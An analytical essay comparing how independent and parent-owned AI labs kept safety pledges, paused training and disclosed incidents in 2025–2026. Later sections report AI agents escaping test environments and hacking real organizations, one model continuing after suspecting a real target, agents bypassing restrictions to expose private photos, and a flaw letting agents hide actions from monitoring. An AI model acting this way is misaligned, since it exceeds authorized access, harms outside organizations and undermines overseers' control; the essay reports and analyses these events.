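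OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic says its policy encouraged them to do so. Both may already have had similar plans, but it is at least plausible that Anthropic, an independent lab, raised the standard at Google DeepMind, a parent-owned one.

Version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a model. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports. The company therefore became less cautious in one way, by accepting fewer limits in advance, and more cautious in another, by disclosing more. Readers of the reports can object to a dangerous decision, but they have no promise to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, kept both the risk reports and the appendix on competitors.

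#### OpenAI

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards. This is one of the most firmly worded promises in any of the frameworks, but it doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do, so the promise to halt is firm only as long as OpenAI leaves the requirements behind it unchanged. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute counted this provision as a retreat from earlier commitments.

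#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind weakened its framework in several places between version 2.0, from February 2025, and version 3.0, later that year. Version 2.0 said the company would update its case for a model's safety through further testing and new analysis of threats, but version 3.0 said it "may" do so if it thought this necessary. One warning sign in version 2.0 was AI that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the doubling and replaced the dates with unspecified "historical rates".

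Version 3.0 also allowed Google to justify a release by how little risk it added compared with competitors' models, which version 2.0 did not. Google gave no reasons for these changes, so some may have been attempts to fix rules that worked badly. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added warning levels for harms that are significant but not severe. But a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google had by then effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions, and the institute recommends that Google reverse this.

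#### Meta

Meta promised in its first framework to stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce the danger enough. But the promise applied only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the disasters on Meta's list. If a rival's model could already help someone carry out a particular attack, the promise would not apply to a Meta model with the same ability.

The change at Meta is the hardest to judge. Its second version also covers a model whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a disaster, which appears broader than the first version's condition. The institute's reviewers nevertheless concluded that Meta had gone back on its pause commitments. They also complained that Meta had narrowed the risks covered and left some thresholds undisclosed.

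| Developer | Kind of lab | Promise to stop | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | Pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level (2023) | No promise to pause alone; competitors' conduct matters (2026) |
| OpenAI | Independent | "Halt further development" at the Critical level (2025) | Requirements can change in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Parent-owned | Pause commitments in earlier versions | Voided in effect, according to a reviewer; risk compared with competitors' |
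| Meta | Parent-owned | Stop if it can't reduce the danger enough (2025) | "Uniquely enable" condition; later retreat, according to reviewers |

The dates give no sign that Google DeepMind and Meta kept their promises for longer than the independent labs. They could have paid for a pause out of advertising revenue, so one would expect them to have held out longer if a parent's money protected its lab from commercial pressure. By the end of 2025, the frameworks of all four labs referred in some way to competitors or to other available models. Anthropic then made the most explicit break, but it had also made the most explicit promise.

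One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The retreat may have damaged public trust, but it is a less convincing explanation for what the other companies did, since OpenAI, Google and Meta had already added their conditions before February 2026.

The danger of these conditions is that each company can use another's standard to excuse its own. If two developers each allow themselves 10% more risk than the other's latest model, the accepted risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single release looks like much of a change. The industry's Frontier Model Forum has made the opposing argument that fixed limits put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors keep weaker safeguards. Both arguments can be right, since a company that ignores its competitors may lose business without making anyone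 safer, and companies that all watch each other may end up less safe than any of them intended.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the index's reviewers, said in comments published by the Future of Life Institute that the companies had once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures, and were now planning to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the written commitments, because a condition about competitors permits a dangerous release but doesn't state a plan to make one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more cautiously from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

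xAI never made a firm enough promise to retreat from. Its framework of August 2025 said that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some emergencies. An earlier draft, from February, had committed xAI to having outsiders test its safeguards, and the final text did not. The draft had also contained specific limits on dangerous abilities. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability, and in August the company published the final framework without them. SpaceX did not yet own xAI, so this was not a parent's doing.

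Unlike xAI and Google, Anthropic published a long explanation of its change. This lets outsiders challenge its reasons, although it doesn't restore the promise.

### Promises to governments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies also accepted eight voluntary commitments drawn up with the White House, on matters such as outside testing, security and reporting what their models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on their public disclosures about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

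The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Several of the sixteen are among the world's largest technology companies and certainly spend money on security, so a score based on disclosure can be far from what a company actually does. OpenAI's first place is therefore good evidence that it was open about its practices, but weaker evidence that it was more careful than companies with a parent.

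The European Union's Code of Practice has more force, since developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Here too the labs do not divide by ownership. Three large parents signed and Meta did not, though all four could afford the lawyers and staff to comply. Meta must still obey the Act, but it turned down specific promises that its closest competitors accepted.

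Signing is not a reliable sign of caution either. Mistral signed, but the Future of Life Institute had found no published framework from the company when it stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Under the code, signatories are supposed to give their framework to the EU's AI Office, but not necessarily to publish it, so Mistral may have an unpublished one. In China, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed safety commitments published by a government research institute. One of the index's reviewers dismissed the commitments of companies without a framework as "generic". Under the Chinese commitments, for example, a company agrees to define realistic baselines for safety but decides for itself what those are.

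## What the two kinds of lab did in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, 60 British legislators accused Google in a letter of breaking a promise it had made at the Seoul summit a year earlier to report publicly on what its most capable models can do. The letter concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google opened to the public on 25 March 2025, though it did not publish the model card until 16 April. Time, which reported the letter, also said Google had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the release. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

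Google explained the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental", a label it had also used for Bard. But within a week it gave the model to users of its free app, and the label didn't reduce the risk to them.

Independent labs had similar lapses that year. OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, more than three weeks before it published the system card. It published no card at all for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was not at the frontier of AI. xAI, which SpaceX did not yet own, released Grok 4 the day after it had to remove antisemitic posts that Grok had written on X, Musk's social network. xAI took six weeks to publish a card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the lab for releasing the model without one.

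| Product | Kind of lab at the time | Released in 2025 | Card published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | Independent | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Parent-owned | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | Independent | 14 April | Never | None published |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Independent | 22 May | 22 May | None |
| Grok 4 | Independent | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

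Ownership explains little here. Google and OpenAI were about equally late, and the most punctual lab and the least punctual both lacked a parent.

Google's reporting had become much more detailed by the time it released Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. The model card has 14 pages and the safety report has 217, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on outside testing, on help with chemical and biological weapons, and on whether the model could tell it was being tested and deliberately underperform.

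Mowshowitz complained that, despite the report's length, he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always won. More importantly, Google disclosed that it could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities. A company that cared only about its image would have had good reason to leave that out. But since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, so the improvement may be due more to the law than to Alphabet.

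### Two delays before any known break-in

In April 2026 one lab of each kind held something back before the public knew of any AI model breaking into an outside company.

Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. Landolt and colleagues analyze this head start in their model of staggered releases.

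Safety was probably not Anthropic's only reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth. A lab that can't serve all its customers gives up less by keeping its most expensive model from most of them. Restricting a powerful model is also good publicity. Both incentives made caution easier, though neither means that the danger was invented.

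Meta delayed Muse, a personal agent that can read its user's email, make payments and book travel. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Reuters that the company had put off the release in April to make the product more secure, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026). Meta released Muse on 8 September, only in the United States. A second agent monitors Muse's planned actions and sometimes makes it ask for permission.

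The delay lasted about five months, longer than any pause in training that OpenAI or Anthropic has announced. Meta was under pressure to finish because it expected to spend more than $130 billion on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026 and wanted income from something besides advertising. This is fairly good evidence that a parent company can accept a costly delay without being forced to by a scandal.

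It is less clear that the delay achieved its purpose. Shah said the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar", but Meta staff were still reporting serious faults in the week of the launch. In one test, an employee asked the agent to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed the employee's private photos. Meta's chief technology officer kept getting logged out. Some of the delay may therefore have been ordinary work on an unfinished product.

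Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the delay in a post on 15 September, three days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reprints the post. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had not asked other companies to delay first: "We just did it as part of our day-to-day work." He said a lab would be careful without any agreement because users won't want an agent that doesn't do what they ask, and because the lab faces "significant liability" if its models cause harm.

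The head of a parent company named liability as a motive, which is useful evidence, but he was arguing against a coordinated slowdown and so had reason to present the existing incentives as sufficient. His first reason applies mainly to the small, frequent errors that Tsoy studied. A user can stop using an agent that leaks her photos, but she can't easily tell whose model would help someone attack a power grid. Muse's delay mostly protected users' private data. Leaks harm users and are a familiar embarrassment for Meta, but the delay is only weak evidence of what Meta would do about a catastrophic risk.

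Zuckerberg also said that Meta had committed the large majority of its computing power to serving people rather than having AI improve itself. A company with billions of users might well do this for commercial reasons. If Meta keeps that commitment, the parent's core business would be directing its lab away from one of the more dangerous kinds of research.

### Pauses after an incident

OpenAI's and Anthropic's announced pauses in training all came after something had gone wrong.

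On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. It then imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced its own measures on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it had halted outside companies' tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

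OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's own report dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

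Those eleven days still seem to have made the company safer, since the exercise turned up real weaknesses. But a pause like this partly makes up for earlier shortcomings, and OpenAI might not have needed to stop if it had tested its containment as hard before September.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer had used the model, although it already knew from the summer's incidents what such a result could lead to.

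OpenAI also gave up less by this decision than it appears. It had begun selling GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so it had little to gain from a newer model. This is the replacement effect at a lab without a parent. Officials were also watching OpenAI closely. In August a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked it to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

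### Google's thirteen days with Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave it only to members of its Fairwind Program, a group of vetted cybersecurity defenders. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over running DeepMind day to day, wrote that releasing a model this capable safely "requires a phased approach". Google said it would use early testers' comments to strengthen the safeguards, and it set no date for a wider release, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

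The wider release came thirteen days later, on 13 October. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers under the page title "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone". In Google's app, however, the model was available only to people who paid at least $20 a month, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* points out.

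In thirteen days, a lab can find and fix an obvious hole in a safeguard, but it can't learn much about how attackers would use the model over time. Google had strong commercial reasons not to wait longer. It had given up on Gemini 3.5 Pro, and The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* describes the release as an attempt to regain ground from OpenAI and Anthropic after months of upheaval at DeepMind. Google also charged developers half its planned price until the end of November.

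Google did keep the version of Argon with specialized cybersecurity abilities limited to Fairwind members, though it said it would admit hundreds more. The public version is supposed to refuse requests that would help with a cyberattack.

OpenAI, an independent lab, moved at about the same speed. It began giving GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations on 3 September and said paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. It too blocked advanced hacking requests in the public version. Google adopted a staged release after Anthropic and OpenAI had both used one, so it may have been following what had become normal practice for such models.

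| What the lab held back | Kind of lab | How long | Before or after a known incident | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from most customers | Independent | From April 2026 | Before | Limited computing power; publicity |
| Meta's Muse agent | Parent-owned | About five months | Before | Unfinished product |
| Some of OpenAI's training for release | Independent | Two weeks | After | Pressure from officials |
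| Anthropic's riskier training | Independent | Several weeks | After | Pressure from officials |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Independent | Up to eleven days | After | Pressure from officials |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Independent | Planned October release dropped | After | GPT-6 Astra already on sale |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from most customers | Parent-owned | Thirteen days | After | Rivals had done the same |

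### One testing fault and four disclosures

The fairest comparison between the two kinds of lab came from an accident. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had hired Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv, to test how well their models could hack. The models had to retrieve information from a made-up company in a test environment that was meant to be closed but was mistakenly connected to the internet. Models from all four developers got into real organizations' systems. In Google's case and one of OpenAI's, the made-up target had the same name as a real organization.

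Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The four companies therefore had similar incidents to report and learned of them from the same tester at about the same time, but they then acted differently.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and announced on 30 July that three of its models had gained access to three organizations' systems. OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). The Information, a technology news site, reported Meta's case on 5 August, and Meta made a statement later that day. According to Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, the model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had recently released, and the company promised a full account once it had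 the facts.

Google waited about seven weeks to confirm that its model had broken into three companies in May. It did so on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked.

| Company | Kind of lab | Date of the event | Date of its disclosure | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | From April 2026 | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Independent | Not published | 4 August | OpenAI |
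| Meta | Parent-owned | Not published | 5 August | The Information |
| Google | Parent-owned | May 2026 | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

Google argued that it did not need to tell the public, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the system as real. It compared the episode to a "bug bounty" program, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). The comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite outsiders to look for flaws and pay them for what they find, and these three companies had invited nobody. Jack Cable, who runs the security start-up Corridor, replied that the real problem was models going beyond their limits and "doing actual cyberattacks".

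Still, Google's incident was less alarming than Anthropic's, in which one model, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on after it suspected that it had reached a real company. Google's security team had also told the three companies most directly affected. A lab has a better excuse for not disclosing a mild incident publicly, but it also has less to lose by disclosing it, which makes Google's seven weeks of silence harder to explain.

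A valuable brand is one explanation, since the fear that kept LaMDA from the public could also lead Google to withhold bad news. But Anthropic and OpenAI were in a different position from Google in July. The Hugging Face attack had put OpenAI under scrutiny from the press and officials, and Anthropic came forward after OpenAI had admitted to the attack. Meta spoke only a day after OpenAI, and it may have been about to make an announcement when The Information published its report. So Google is the only real outlier, and one slow company is weak evidence about corporate parents in general.

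The labs shared the fault with Irregular. A person familiar with the tests told Sabin that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A large parent with an experienced security department might have caught this misunderstanding, but Google and Meta, which both have such departments, did not.

### OpenAI's other incidents

OpenAI was slower in another case. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had left their test environment through a previously unknown flaw, a much more serious failure than using an open connection. Later in July, OpenAI said that its agents had carried out the attack, and it published a technical report in August.

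OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites during the summer. The Associated Press reported this in late September, after OpenAI disclosed it. Another case involved the Australian government's Medicare portal. On 16 September the company published a new framework for reporting incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of models misbehaving. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

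This probably shows both unusual openness and how much OpenAI had failed to notice or mention earlier. OpenAI was searching its records because of the Hugging Face attack, and it is hard to say how much of this would have come out if its agents had attacked a less prominent target.

Anthropic's first account may have been incomplete too. It reported a fourth break-in in September, after one of its researchers resigned over safety, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes.

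### Grok's images and SpaceX

At the end of December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to remove their clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

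xAI's first response, on 9 January, was to limit image requests on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images but also meant that xAI was charging for the feature. Five days later X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualized pictures of people after that.

Google had faced a much milder scandal in 2024, over Gemini's inaccurate historical pictures, and had stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. The contrast fits the idea that a parent company with a brand to protect reacts strongly to embarrassing output, but Musk's dislike of content restrictions explains it at least as well.

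SpaceX did not own xAI in January, so it can't be blamed for the images or for the first response. Within weeks, while the investigations were still open, it agreed to buy the lab. By June it had not visibly rebuilt xAI's safety team.

SpaceX may have had little to fear. A family that depends on its Starlink satellite internet service in a remote area is unlikely to cancel because of a chatbot, and a government that needs a satellite launched has few other companies to choose from. So R, the term in the release inequality for damage to the parent's other businesses, could be small even for a very public scandal. A search engine is much more exposed, because its users can switch in seconds and have to trust its answers. A parent's exposure therefore depends on what it sells and to whom, as well as on how large and famous it is.

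### Whether independent labs really paused more

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in training, while Google and Meta announced none. There are at least three problems with concluding from this that independent labs were more cautious.

First, the independent labs had the most dangerous models for most of the year. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for its hacking ability, so it needed safeguards even during development. Google had no comparable model on sale until Argon, so it had less reason to stop.

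This excuse grew weaker in October, when Argon matched Astra's score on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, as Engadget reported. But the index doesn't measure hacking in particular, and Google's decision to keep the specialized version from the public suggests that it took the danger of hacking seriously.

Second, OpenAI had the most serious incident, and stopping after its own agents attacked another company is not good evidence of extra caution. It is fairer to compare what each developer did after the break-ins during Irregular's tests. Anthropic suspended some tests and some training. Google said it had worked with Irregular on changes to the testing process, and Meta opened an investigation. On this narrower comparison, Anthropic still did more than either parent-owned lab, but one of its models also kept going when it should have stopped.

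Third, outsiders can count only the pauses and incidents they hear about. Suppose Anthropic's three break-ins happened in three of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, one in each. A lab with the same record that checked a random tenth of its runs would have a 73% chance of finding none of them. If it found none, it could truthfully say it knew of no incidents, and it would have no reason to pause.

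OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, look for weaknesses in its internal systems. In October they reported several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its main safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. These findings make OpenAI look worse than a company that has the same weaknesses but never allowed such a review.

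Pauses can be just as hard to see. Meta's delay of Muse became widely known when an executive explained it at the launch, five months after the delay began. If Google stopped a training run for a week because of a worrying test result, it might tell nobody, since DeepMind has no outside investors to reassure and Google doesn't need to explain a gap in the lab's revenue. Parent-owned labs may therefore have paused more often than is publicly known, though they could also carry on after a bad result without the public noticing.
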